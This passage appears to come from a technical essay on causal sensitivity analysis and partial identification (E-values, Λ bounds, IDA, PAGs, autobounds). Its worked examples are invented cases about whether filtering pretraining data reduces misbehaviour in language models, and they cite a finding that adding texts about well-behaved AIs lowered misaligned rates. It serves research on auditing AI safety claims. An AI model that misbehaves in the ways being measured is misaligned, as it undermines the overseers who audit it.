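In the 1950s, researchers found that lung cancer was about nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a genetic trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer, without smoking causing the cancer. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out how strong such a trait would have to be to explain the difference.

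Suppose smoking is harmless and a trait X raises the risk of lung cancer. The gap between smokers and non-smokers is widest if people without X never get lung cancer. The ratio of the two cancer rates then equals the ratio of the shares who have X, so a ninefold cancer ratio requires X to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 5% of non-smokers had X, at least 45% of smokers would need it. If more than one non-smoker in nine had it, X could not explain the gap. For heavy smokers the cancer ratio was about 60 (Zwahlen 2009, *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*), and nobody could suggest a trait so unevenly spread. X must also raise the risk of cancer at least ninefold (Leppälä 2023, *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*).

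Cornfield couldn't rule out a hidden trait, but he changed the question from whether one existed to whether one that strong was plausible. People who know a field can argue about that with evidence.

### Limiting the link with treatment: Λ and Γ

The statistician Zhiqiang Tan's marginal sensitivity model limits how strongly a hidden cause can influence who gets treated. Its parameter, Λ (lambda), applies to odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the invented industry 40% of developers filter, so the odds of filtering are 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67. Λ is the largest factor by which also knowing the hidden cause, such as how careful each developer is, could multiply or divide a particular developer's odds. At Λ = 1 there is no hidden confounder. At Λ = 2 the odds lie between 0.33 and 1.33, so a developer's chance of filtering is between 25% and 57%. An auditor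 who has measured characteristics such as model size applies the same limit among developers that are alike in those respects.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* (2023) expresses the model as limits on weights. The filtered models have to stand in for the whole industry, and a hidden cause may make some kinds of model too rare or too common among them. Each model may therefore count for more or less than one. The weight limits are the model's own group's share plus the other group's share divided or multiplied by Λ. For Λ = 2,

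filtered models: 0.40 + 0.60 ÷ 2 = 0.70 to 0.40 + 0.60 × 2 = 1.60

unfiltered models: 0.60 + 0.40 ÷ 2 = 0.80 to 0.60 + 0.40 × 2 = 1.40

If each model either passes or fails, 0.10 and 0.30 are the shares that fail. We get bounds by giving the failing models the most extreme weights. If everyone used filters, the failure rate would be between 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07 and 1.60 × 0.10 = 0.16. If no one did, it would be between 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24 and 1.40 × 0.30 = 0.42. The effect of filtering is therefore between 0.07 − 0.42 = −0.35 and 0.16 − 0.24 = −0.08, and these bounds are sharp. If models instead misbehave at intermediate rates with the same averages, the bounds can only be narrower. At higher values of Λ, the calculation must also keep the average weight at 1.

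| Λ | Chance that a developer filters, given the hidden cause | Effect of filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | −0.20 |
| 1.5 | 31% to 50% | −0.28 to −0.13 |
| 2 | 25% to 57% | −0.35 to −0.08 |
| 3 | 18% to 67% | −0.43 to 0 |
| 5 | 12% to 77% | −0.47 to 0.14 |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | −0.54 to 0.46 |

The range first includes zero at Λ = 3, so the auditor can guarantee that filtering reduced misbehaviour as long as no hidden cause changes the odds of filtering by a factor of 3 or more.

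Limits on Λ help most when misbehaviour is rare and worst-case bounds are too wide to be useful. If 0.1% of filtered models and 0.3% of unfiltered ones failed, the bounds without assumptions would be 100 percentage points wide. At Λ = 2, the effect would lie between −0.35 and −0.08 points. Limits on Λ can also be used in experiments with an instrument, such as the randomised filter that leaked. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (2026) finds that the bounds for yes-or-no outcomes approach the ordinary instrumental-variable bounds as Λ grows, and that a finite Λ can make them narrower than the ordinary ones.

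An older parameter, Γ (gamma), introduced by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, limits the ratio between the odds of treatment for two units with the same measured characteristics, whereas Λ compares one unit with the average of its kind. At Λ = 2, one developer may have odds of 0.33 and another 1.33, a ratio of 4. Tan (2022) shows in *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* that, in general, a limit of Λ implies a limit of Γ = Λ², while a limit of Γ implies that Λ is no larger than Γ. In the example, zero enters the range at Λ = 3 but at a Γ of about 3.9. "Robust up to 3" may therefore mean different things in two audits if one used Λ and the other used Γ.

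### Limiting both links: the E-value

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, describe a hidden cause with two ratios. One, written RR_EU, is how many times as common the hidden cause is in one treatment group as in the other. The other, RR_UD, is how many times as frequent the outcome is with the hidden cause as without it. The largest factor by which such a cause could distort the observed ratio of outcomes is

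B = (RR_EU × RR_UD) ÷ (RR_EU + RR_UD − 1)

The formula holds for any number of hidden causes of any kind, provided the two ratios describe them jointly. It also strengthens Cornfield's argument. In one large study, the smoking ratio was 10.73. A trait that was 10.73 times as common among smokers and multiplied the risk of cancer by 10.73 would satisfy both of Cornfield's conditions, but B would be only 5.63, and smoking would still nearly double the risk. To explain the whole association, both ratios would have to reach 20.95.

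That last figure is an E-value. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, define it as the smallest strength that a hidden cause would need in both links to explain away an observed ratio RR:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

When a risk ratio is below 1, the analyst first inverts it. The filtered models fail a third as often as the unfiltered ones, so the inverted ratio is RR = 3 and the E-value is 3 + √6, or about 5.4.

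For example, suppose the filter does nothing, and all developers that don't filter are careless, as are 18% of those that do. Careless developers' models fail 30% of the time, and careful developers' models fail 5.5% of the time. The auditor would then find the observed failure rates of 0.10 with the filter and 0.30 without it. Carelessness is about 5.4 times as common among developers that don't filter, and it multiplies the failure rate by about 5.4.

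The threshold of Λ = 3 comes from a different imaginary industry, where 30% of the unfiltered models and 10% of the filtered ones have a flaw that makes them fail with or without a filter, and no other model fails. The flaw is three times as common among the unfiltered models, and it predicts failure perfectly. Λ limits how strongly the hidden cause is linked to filtering but not how strongly it is linked to misbehaviour, so its worst case is always a perfect predictor. The E-value requires both links to be equally strong, and a hidden cause that predicts failure less well has to be more unevenly spread between the groups to produce the same difference in failure rates.

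Both thresholds are valid, and the auditor should choose between them based on what they fear, not because 5.4 sounds more reassuring than 3. If developers decide whether to filter after seeing how their previous models behaved, the hidden cause may predict misbehaviour very well, so the relevant threshold is 3.

Neither threshold accounts for sampling error, which matters when there are few models to compare. Suppose 4 of the industry's 40 filtered models fail, and 18 of its 60 unfiltered ones. The unfiltered failure rate is 3 times the filtered rate, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 1.1 to 8.2, and the E-value for its lower end is only 1.4. VanderWeele and Ding recommend reporting this E-value alongside the one for the ratio itself. They also warn that the E-value doesn't cover measurement error or selective reporting, both of which are likely when developers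 grade and publish their own tests.

### Shares of explained variation

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that methods in Cornfield's tradition, which use ratios, work best for outcomes such as pass or fail and are less convenient for average effects. Many tests of models produce scores, which analysts usually compare by regression. In a linear regression, the error from leaving out a hidden cause equals its association with the outcome multiplied by its imbalance between the treatment groups. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) restates both factors as a partial R², the share of the remaining variation that the hidden cause would explain after the measured variables are accounted for. The paper's robustness value is a threshold on this scale. A hidden cause that explains less than that share of the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome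 can't bring the estimate to zero.

For the invented industry, the robustness value is about 22%. Cinelli and Hazlett also recommend reporting an extreme case, in which the hidden cause explains all the remaining variation in the outcome. It would then need to explain only 5.6% of the variation in filtering. The threshold for Λ came from the same case, a flaw that predicts failure perfectly. In the E-value example, developers' carelessness had two equal risk ratios, but on this scale it explains 73% of the variation in filtering and only 2% of the remaining variation in failure. An auditor therefore can't assume that a hidden cause with two equally strong links on one scale has equally strong links on another.

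Few researchers make such calculations. Cinelli and Hazlett found 64 papers from 2017 in three leading political science journals that made causal claims without a randomised experiment. Four of them included a formal sensitivity analysis.

### Hidden causes in comparisons of released models

At least three hidden causes could distort comparisons of released models: calendar time, developer care and post-training.

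König and colleagues point out that newer model families need much less computing than older ones to reach the same benchmark score. Better architectures could be the reason, but developers have also increasingly tuned their training data to resemble benchmark tasks, so an analyst may credit the architecture with an effect of the data. Researchers have tried to separate the two by fine-tuning every model on material related to the test, so that old and new models have had similar preparation. They found that differences in preparation account for an important part of the apparent progress. However, scores after fine-tuning measure how well a model adapts rather than what pretraining did.

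Release dates are public, so an auditor can compare models from the same year. The other changes that came with the years are harder to observe. There are some estimates of how much architecture matters. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) adjust for model size and amount of training data, and associate three common architectural features with gains of 1.5 to 3.4 points in benchmark accuracy. These gains are modest, but they concern capabilities, and dispositions may not respond in the same way.

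Developer care is vaguer, but experiments can show how much a single careful choice might matter. When Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AIs, the misaligned rate fell by a factor of five. Suppose some developers in the invented industry quietly did the same. With RR_UD = 5 in the formula for B, RR_EU must be at least 6 before this practice could explain the whole difference between the groups. That would happen if five in six of the developers that filter added such documents and none of the others did. Such a strong pattern is not absurd if the same safety team makes both decisions.

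Post-training directly shapes the behaviour of finished assistants. An auditor can remove it from the comparison by testing only base models, which have had only pretraining, as Liu and colleagues do. The drawback is that most safety claims are about the finished assistant.

Several moderate causes can combine into a strong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the unfiltered models are old but only 40% of the filtered ones, and that old models misbehave three times as often as new ones. The ratios are 2 and 3, so B is 1.5 and filtering still at least halves misbehaviour. Suppose also that 60% of the unfiltered models and 20% of the filtered ones had little post-training, which doubles misbehaviour. B is again 1.5. But if age and post-training are unrelated within each group, old models with little post-training are six times as common among the unfiltered models, and they misbehave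 six times as often as new models with plenty of it. B for the combination is 36 ÷ 11, or about 3.3, which is enough to explain away a ratio of 3.

The formula assumes the worst case that fits the two ratios. If we use the actual shares in this example and assume that the effects multiply, age and post-training together distort the ratio by a factor of only 1.9, and filtering still reduces misbehaviour by about 36%. So knowing how common each hidden cause is can be more useful than knowing how strong it is.

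### Inferring the data from the outputs

Liu and colleagues show how much can be learned by comparing released models when much of the training data is undisclosed. They collected 92 open base models, mostly from 2019 to 2024, ranging from 11 million to 110 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded the architecture and what its documentation disclosed about the training data. They then fitted a regression based on decision trees to predict scores on 12 benchmarks, and tested it on models left out of the fitting.

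Predicting benchmark scores from architecture and data, as well as model size and number of training tokens, reduced the error on every benchmark by about 3% to 28%. Models trained on a larger share of code scored better on programming but, beyond a certain point, worse on several language tasks. A code share of 15–25% seemed to balance the two. Models whose outputs resembled web text did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

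Many developers had not disclosed their mix of training data, so Liu and colleagues estimated it from text the models generated. They gave each base model only the marker that opens a text, let it write 5,000 to 10,000 texts, and had a language model sort these into web, code, books, reference and academic writing. A base model learns to imitate the distribution of its training text, so if it imitated perfectly, enough samples would reproduce the original mix.

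The researchers validated two parts of this procedure. A human annotator checked the classifier's labels on 300 real pretraining documents, and the agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.746, where 1 is perfect. For models with a known data mix, the estimated share of web text correlated with the true share at 0.916. Finer features of style, such as sentence length, matched less well.

The high correlation shows that the method ranks models well, but the estimates could still all be too high or too low. The check was also possible only for developers who disclosed their data, and the method is most needed for those who didn't. The categories are much too coarse for safety claims. "Web" doesn't distinguish stories about scheming machines from recipes. Even in the largest sample, a kind of document that makes up one text in 10,000 would appear only about once.

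The estimate is also open to confounding, because it comes from the trained model's outputs, which depend on more than the training data. If some feature of training made a model both write like the web and repeat falsehoods, web-like output would correlate with poor TruthfulQA scores whatever the data contained.

Liu and colleagues tested that possibility with an experiment. They trained models of 460 million parameters on 10 billion tokens each, varying the shares of code and web text. The results largely agreed with the patterns among released models, except that a model with 50% web text did slightly better than one with 30% on their main TruthfulQA measure. This is causal evidence, but only for small models and capability tests. They describe their main analysis as observational and list selective release and changes over time among its weaknesses.

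### Who sets the dial

Nobody knows the right value of Λ, or of similar parameters in other sensitivity analyses. A developer could compute the threshold first and then claim that hidden causes are surely weaker than that. VanderWeele and Ding accept that this complaint about subjectivity is reasonable, and they offer the E-value partly as a reply. The analyst reports how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the result, and readers decide whether a cause that strong is plausible.

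Readers then need to judge whether a hidden cause that strong is plausible. VanderWeele and Ding say that in medicine and social science, variables that double or triple the rates of both the treatment and the outcome are uncommon. This may not hold for language models, where a single change to the training data altered misbehaviour fivefold.

Benchmarking is a more systematic way to choose a value. The analyst assumes that the hidden cause is at most as strong as some measured cause, or at most twice as strong, and calculates the resulting bounds. Cinelli and Hazlett's main example is a study of how violence in Darfur affected attitudes to peace. Attackers singled out women for sexual violence but otherwise struck villages more or less indiscriminately, so one can argue that within a village no hidden cause predicted who was harmed as well as gender did. Many researchers have compared the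 hidden cause with the raw coefficients of the measured ones. Cinelli and Hazlett show that this can mislead, because the hidden cause has already distorted those coefficients, and they derive formal bounds to use instead.

Even a formal benchmark depends on which observed variables the hidden cause is compared with. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML*, Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) used a case based on the travel company Booking.com to ask whether customers who buy an extra, such as a taxi transfer, go on to make more bookings. The hidden cause they worried about was customer loyalty. On simulated data, where the true effect was 0.070, the ordinary estimate was 0.123. Assuming that loyalty mattered as much as membership status gave a range of 0.084 to 0.162, which excludes the true effect. Allowing for sampling error lowered the bottom of the range to 0.071, which was still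 slightly too high. In the company's real data, a benchmark that combined all the stand-ins for loyalty put the lower bound below zero. The company's analysts and domain experts concluded, perhaps rightly, that the effect was fairly robust, but that conclusion depended on their judgement that such strong hidden influence was implausible.

For released models, size is the best-measured feature to use as a benchmark for a hidden cause's strength. In the data of Liu and colleagues, knowing size and training tokens cut the typical error in predicting scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 12.0 points to 4.8. Adding all the other features lowered it only to 4.1. A hidden cause that affected knowledge as much as size does would therefore be very strong. But size may have little to do with deception, while developer care may have a great deal to do with it. Assuming that a hidden cause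 is no stronger than size could therefore rule out little for knowledge and be false for deception. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends naming the specific confounders that might be missing and comparing the E-value with known associations for them. An auditor could also require the developer to commit to a benchmark before anyone sees the results.

Another response is to treat the strength of confounding as uncertain. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) reformulates thresholds in terms of probabilities, on the grounds that thresholds only describe how strong a confounder would have to be. An auditor could then report a 90% chance, for example, that filtering helped. The auditor still needs probabilities for different strengths of confounding, and two auditors with different starting beliefs could get different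 answers from the same data. A 90% chance is also a different kind of claim from a guarantee, since it allows that the filter did nothing in some of the cases the auditor considers possible.

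## Effects that an incomplete causal graph still fixes

The calculations about hidden causes assumed that the auditor knew the direction of the effects. In a training corpus, many features vary together, and it is often unclear which causes which. For example, a developer may add synthetic text (text written by a model) because it wants more technical material, or the increase in technical material may be a side effect of adding synthetic text. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. If some arrows are unknown, an analyst can compute the effect under every graph that fits the evidence and keep the conclusions that hold in all of them.

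### What independence tests leave open

Suppose an auditor knows the year of the web crawl, the share of synthetic text and the misbehaviour rate for many models. One possible graph is year → synthetic share → misbehaviour. In this graph, year and misbehaviour are correlated only through the synthetic share, so the correlation vanishes among models with the same synthetic share. Reversing both arrows gives the same pattern, as does a graph in which the synthetic share affects both of the other variables. Independence tests on these three variables therefore can't tell the three graphs apart, however much data the auditor has.

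In the graph year → synthetic share ← misbehaviour, by contrast, year and misbehaviour are uncorrelated overall but correlated among models with the same synthetic share. Tests can detect this arrangement, called a v-structure, in which two variables with no arrow between them both point at a third.

*Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann, 2009) builds on a general version of this result. Two graphs imply the same independences when they connect the same pairs of variables and contain the same v-structures. All such graphs form an equivalence class. Its usual summary is a completed partially directed acyclic graph (CPDAG), which has an arrow where the direction is the same in every graph in the class and a plain line where it differs. "Acyclic" means that no variable affects itself through a loop.

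The CPDAG for the three indistinguishable graphs has two undirected edges. Common sense can determine the directions that the tests leave open, because neither the synthetic share nor a finished model's behaviour can change the year of the crawl. Of the three graphs, only year → synthetic share → misbehaviour is consistent with this.

A CPDAG is valid only if the auditor has measured every common cause of the variables. A partial ancestral graph, or PAG, drops this requirement. Each end of a line in a PAG has one of three marks. A tail means the variable at that end causes the other, perhaps indirectly, and an arrowhead means it does not cause the other. A circle means some graphs in the class have a tail there and others have an arrowhead. A line with arrowheads at both ends therefore indicates a hidden common cause, such as a single model that wrote part of two corpora whose lineage nobody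 recorded.

Both diagrams also depend on faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from a missing arrow rather than a numerical coincidence.

### IDA: one effect for each admissible graph

Maathuis and colleagues wanted to know which genes to switch off in the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* to change its output of riboflavin (vitamin B2). They had measurements of gene activity but no experiments and no causal graph. Their method, IDA, estimates the CPDAG, extracts the possible parents of the treatment, and runs one regression for each possible set of parents, as summarised in *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (Nandy, Maathuis and Richardson, 2014).

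A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing directly at it. If there are no hidden causes, anything that affects both X and Y must affect X through X's parents. If all relations are also linear, the effect of X on Y is therefore the coefficient of X in a regression of Y on X and X's parents, unless Y is itself a parent of X, in which case the effect is zero.

In one example, the CPDAG has three plain lines, X₁–X₂, X₁–X₄ and X₂–X₃. These lines can be directed in eight ways, but four of them would create a new v-structure, which the tests would have detected. In the remaining four graphs, X₁ has no parents in one, X₂ as its parent in two, and X₄ as its parent in one. The method therefore runs the regression without adjustment, then adjusting for X₂, then adjusting for X₄, and reports the three coefficients as the possible effects of X₁.

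Listing all the graphs becomes infeasible beyond about ten variables, but Maathuis and colleagues prove that it is unnecessary. One can instead try each way of directing the plain lines that touch X₁ and discard any that creates a new v-structure at X₁. This gives the same distinct values and loses only the count of how many graphs produce each one. That count would be a poor guide to probability, because there is no reason to assume the graphs in a class are equally likely.

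If all the values are positive, the effect is positive. The smallest absolute value is a lower bound on the size of the effect. Maathuis and colleagues rank genes by this bound to choose which experiments to run first.

### An unknown arrow between synthetic and technical text

An invented case has three variables, each measured in standard deviations. S is the share of synthetic text in a model's training data, T is the share of technical text, and M is the misbehaviour rate. The direct effect on M is 0.10 for S and 0.40 for T. S and T have a correlation of 0.5, and nobody knows which affects the other.

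The tests alone allow even more possible effects. All three pairs are connected, so there is no v-structure and all three edges of the CPDAG are undirected. In some of the graphs it represents, M is a parent of S, so the effect of S on M is zero. IDA would return 0, 0.10 and 0.30. But the developer fixed the data before anyone measured the finished model's behaviour, so both edges at M must point towards it, which rules out the zero effect.

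If T affects S, then T is a parent of S, so the regression adjusts for T and the effect of S is 0.10. If S affects T, then S has no parents, and its effect includes the part that goes through T, the technical share, for a total of 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.30.

| Increase of one standard deviation in | Effect on M if T affects S | Effect on M if S affects T |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| T | 0.45 | 0.40 |
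| both | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In this case, the auditor can guarantee that synthetic text raises misbehaviour by at least 0.10, even without knowing the direction of the arrow. Changing both shares together has an effect of 0.50 in either graph, although the effect of changing each one separately differs between the graphs. Nandy and colleagues extend IDA to such joint interventions.

Now suppose the direct effect of S is −0.10. If T affects S, the total effect is −0.10. If S affects T, it is −0.10 + 0.20 = +0.10. The incomplete graph no longer fixes the sign, so a developer who cuts synthetic text to make its model safer might make it less safe. The identified set contains only these two values, so the auditor can still say that the effect has a magnitude of 0.10.

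Rewording the claim to cover only the direct effect can also help, because that effect is the same in both graphs. These total effects apply when a developer changes the synthetic share and lets the technical share follow. A developer who holds the technical share fixed, for example by replacing synthetic manuals with human ones, gets only the direct effect. The developer could also find the unknown arrow's direction without a training run, since the arrow concerns how the data is assembled. It could generate more synthetic text, build the corpus in the usual way and count the technical documents.

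### When some common causes are hidden

IDA gives wrong answers if the auditor has not measured a common cause of S and M, such as the care a developer takes. Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence*, start from a PAG instead. They call an effect identifiable if one formula computes it correctly from the observed data in every graph that the PAG represents. The effect of S in the S and T example would not meet this standard, because the two graphs need different formulas, even though each graph fixes the effect.

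The algorithm returns either a formula or "FAIL". It keeps the variables that might influence the outcome once the treatments are set, and groups together those that might share hidden causes. For each group, it then tries to eliminate all the other variables one at a time. It can eliminate a variable only if no hidden cause could connect it to something it may affect. Where circles at both ends of a line leave the order unclear, it treats the connected variables as a block. If every elimination succeeds, the algorithm multiplies the results for the groups. In one example PAG with two treatments and three outcomes, the effect is P(y₁, y₂ | x₁) × P(y₃ | x₂), which can be computed directly from the data.

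Whether a PAG fixes an effect often depends on whether it contains a visible edge, an arrow for which the PAG rules out a hidden common cause. Suppose that developers' budgets are unrelated to the strictness of their local laws, that both are associated with filtering, and that neither is associated with misbehaviour among developers with the same filtering policy. Among developers that filter, those under lax laws probably had some other reason to do so, and care is a likely one. If care also reduced misbehaviour, lax laws would be associated with less misbehaviour in this group. The auditor finds no such association, so under faithfulness filtering and misbehaviour have no hidden common cause, and the raw difference in misbehaviour between filtered and unfiltered models is the effect of filtering.

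This conclusion is consistent with the warning by König and colleagues that observational data alone cannot show a comparison to be free of confounders, because the conclusion also relies on faithfulness, the assumption that independences in the data don't come from effects that exactly cancel. Without that assumption, budget might affect misbehaviour directly and exactly cancel the association that care creates, and the tests would find the same independence.

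If the algorithm fails, an analyst can still look for a set of possible effects, as in IDA. *New Rules for Causal Identification with Background Knowledge* (Wang, Tao and Zhou, 2024) speeds up the search for such a set in a PAG. It also gives two new rules for working out what else follows when an expert supplies the direction of an arrow. A complete list of such rules has existed since 1995 for graphs without hidden causes, but with hidden causes there was still none that covered every kind of background knowledge. The search finds only effects that an analyst can estimate by adjusting for measured variables. Some graphs in the class may imply effects that no adjustment recovers, so a safety claim could hold for every reported value and still be false.

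*Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence* (Bellot, 2023) instead computes an interval that contains the effect under every graph in the class. The baseline is the worst-case range, whose width is the share of cases in which the treatment did not happen. If an intervention sets three variables at once, this is the share of cases without that exact combination, which is usually large. In one of Bellot's examples, the PAG shows that only one of the three variables might share a hidden cause with the outcome, so the width depends on that variable alone. If the full combination occurred in 15% of cases and that variable took its intervention value in 50% (invented figures), the width would fall from 0.85 to 0.50.

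Bellot also tried the method on data about proteins that pass signals inside cells. It gave bounds of 0.112 and 0.312 on the chance that three proteins would all be highly active if a fourth were switched off. The graph that biologists generally accept gives a single value of 0.186. The bounds don't allow for sampling error. Nobody has shown that they are sharp in general, so the data may support a narrower range. A range that is too wide can prevent a developer from establishing a guarantee that holds, but it can't produce a false one.

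### Filtered corpora are selected samples

Most of this work on PAGs assumes that the sample was not selected on the basis of the variables under study, but a filter does select on them. In another invented example, half of all documents mention AI, half are synthetic, and the two properties are independent. A filter removes the documents that have both. Among the remaining documents, none of those that mention AI are synthetic, while half of the others are. An auditor who tests only the filtered corpus will find a strong association that the filter created. Released models are also a selected sample if developers withhold the ones that behave badly.

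*Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (Chen and Mooij, 2026) extends identification from partial ancestral graphs (PAGs) to data with selection bias. Its algorithm is sound, meaning that any formula it returns is correct for every graph the PAG represents, including those with hidden selection. It is also complete, so it returns "FAIL" only when the data cannot determine the effect in at least one of those graphs. The algorithm also accepts PAGs that draw on experiments and background knowledge.

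The formula gives the effect within the selected population. For a filtered corpus, that is the effect of some property among documents like those that passed the filter. A developer who claims that the filter prevented a behaviour is making a claim about the removed documents, which the formula does not cover. Recovering effects in the full population is a separate problem, which Chen and Mooij set aside. A developer could avoid much of the difficulty by keeping the removed documents, or at least a random sample of them, for the auditor.

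### Bounds by optimisation over response types

When the graph is known but hidden causes prevent a single answer, an analyst can sort units by how they would respond to treatment, as Balke and Pearl did for imperfect compliance. If each model in the invented industry either misbehaves or does not, it has one of four response types: it misbehaves with or without a filter, behaves either way, misbehaves only without the filter, or misbehaves only with it. Models observed with the same filter status and the same behavior can belong to only two of these types.

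| Observed group | Share of industry | Possible types |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, misbehaves | 0.04 | misbehaves either way, harmed |
| Filtered, behaves | 0.36 | behaves either way, helped |
| Unfiltered, misbehaves | 0.18 | misbehaves either way, helped |
| Unfiltered, behaves | 0.42 | behaves either way, harmed |

The effect of filtering is the share of models it harms minus the share it helps. Filtering helps at most 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54 of models and harms at most 0.04 + 0.42 = 0.46, which reproduces the worst-case range. The program is linear because the effect and the constraints from the data are all sums of unknown shares. Assumptions add further constraints; monotone response, for example, sets the share of harmed models to zero.

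*An Automated Approach to Causal Inference in Discrete Settings* (Duarte, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2023) generalises the idea in an algorithm called autobounds. The user supplies a graph, the data, any further assumptions and the effect of interest, and the algorithm writes and solves the program. Every variable must have a finite number of values except the hidden causes, which can be of any kind because only the responses they produce matter.

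Many of these programs are not linear. If separate hidden causes act on two parts of a graph, the share of units with a given pair of response types is a product of two unknowns. An ordinary solver may then stop at a local minimum, and an auditor would publish a range that is too narrow. Autobounds divides the space of possibilities into regions, computes limits that are certain to hold within each, and discards regions that cannot contain the extreme. It is suitable for guarantees because, as *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) points out, the limits reached so far are still valid if the computation has to stop early, though they may be wider than necessary.

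*Learning From Imperfect Research Designs* (Cooper, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) adapts autobounds to real studies. It handles continuous outcomes by sorting them into ever finer bins, and its new procedure makes the allowance for sampling error 3.8 to 7.1 times narrower in simulations. The paper also reanalyses published work. In a study of bombing in the Vietnam War, no possible mixture of response types satisfied both the data and the exclusion restriction, so the assumption was false as stated. In a study of whether voting is habit-forming, the main claim no longer held if the campaign that encouraged people to vote had even a slight direct effect on later voting. An auditor could likewise check whether a developer's assumptions are consistent with the data and whether the conclusions still hold when those assumptions are slightly relaxed.

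The main obstacle is the size of the program, since a yes-or-no outcome with five yes-or-no causes has 2³² response types, more than four billion. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) writes out the program for a treatment and an outcome with n values each. It has nⁿ × n unknowns, which is 8 when n is 2 and 100 billion when n is 10. For questions about whether a treatment was necessary or sufficient for an outcome, the paper derives a far smaller program that gives the same answer.

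*A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026) shows when a single linear program is enough to compute causal bounds. The result covers graphs in which each group of confounded variables has at most two hidden causes, and an analyst can check its conditions on the graph. Whether a linear program is enough can also depend on the quantity being bounded. If two effects involve separate hidden causes, their sum is linear, but the probability that both outcomes occur is a product and therefore nonlinear. Bellot's software package, partialid, uses the linear method where it can and slower methods elsewhere.

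Auditors of training data may find it easier to defend an order of events than a full graph, because developers collect data before training and test models afterwards. *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (2026) computes bounds on causal effects from such an order alone. These bounds are generally wider than those from a complete graph, but they can't be wrong because of a guessed arrow. Experiments can narrow bounds that are too wide. To find the experiments that would narrow them most, *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) adds the result of each possible experiment to the optimization problem as another constraint.

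Other researchers train neural networks to estimate bounds, partly because exact methods can fail to converge on complicated problems, as *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) notes. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* trains a network on artificial causal systems whose true effects are known. Given 100 observations, the network produced intervals with an average width of 0.67 in about 9 milliseconds. An older sampling method took over a second and gave a width of 0.71. Both methods' intervals contained the true range in every run. But the test used only two yes-or-no variables, for which exact formulas already exist, and the theoretical guarantee requires unlimited data and a perfectly trained network. For now, an auditor could use such a network to estimate a bound but would still want an exact method to confirm it.

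### Faithfulness, and too few documented models

Faithfulness can fail even with unlimited data. In the S and T example, suppose the direct effect of S is −0.20. The correlation between S and M is then −0.20 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0, although S affects M. In the test results, S and M are unrelated overall but related once T is held fixed, which indicates a v-structure. The resulting graph is S → T ← M, in which misbehaviour causes technical text. IDA would then give an estimate of zero for the effect of each share on misbehaviour, even though the direct effect of T is 0.40.

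The error is detectable in this case because M comes after T and so cannot affect it. There may be no such ordering to check when both variables are features of the data. Exact cancellation is unlikely in nature, but a developer who adjusts one ingredient to offset another is trying to produce it.

Near-cancellation is more common and does the same damage in a finite sample. A reliable graph requires what Bellot calls strong faithfulness, which excludes links that are too weak for the tests to detect. How weak that is depends on the number of observations. In the usual test, n models can reveal a correlation r, with k other variables held fixed, if

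½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)) × √(n − k − 3) > 1.96

Islam and Zaman found 14 open-source or reproducible entries among the 41 they scored, and only three that stated the composition of the data by domain. With 14 models, the sample correlation has to exceed 0.53 for the test to detect it. With three, the square root in the test is zero, so the test can never detect a correlation. In the original S and T example, the correlation between S and M with T held fixed is about 0.10, and an auditor would need roughly 410 models for an even chance of detecting it. Several models from one family provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

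When data is scarce, weak tests can hide uncertainty by shrinking the set of possible effects that IDA reports. The three correlations in the example are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.30. If 14 models showed these values, all three would fall below the threshold of 0.53, and the algorithm would delete every line. S would then have no possible parents, so IDA would run one regression and report a single effect of 0.30, even though the true effect might be 0.10.

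An auditor can avoid this by not treating a test that fails to detect dependence as proof of independence. The safest version keeps every line in the graph and relies only on the order of events. For S and T, this gives the same set as before, 0.10 and 0.30, without assuming faithfulness. If the data has ten features, any of the other nine could be a parent of the one under study, so the auditor would run 2⁹ = 512 regressions, one for each possible set of parents, and check whether the claim holds in all of them. This still assumes linear effects and no hidden causes.

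Bellot shows that if hidden causes are also possible, then without faithfulness every variable in the PAG must be connected to every other, and the bounds return to the worst case. In the invented industry, the misbehaviour rate if everyone filtered could again be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. To narrow that range, the auditor needs experiments or the developer's own records of how it chose the data. A developer with the budget to train 410 small models for the tests could instead set the synthetic and technical shares at random in each one, and would not need to infer the arrows.

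## What one training run can show

A developer can train hundreds of small models for an experiment but may be able to afford only one training run for a large model. That run still uses many millions of documents, and researchers can compare them with similar documents that were left out. Each document is a treated or untreated unit, and the outcome is the trained model's score on that document. The score usually reflects the probability the model assigns to the text, so a memorised document scores high.

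### Randomised inclusion

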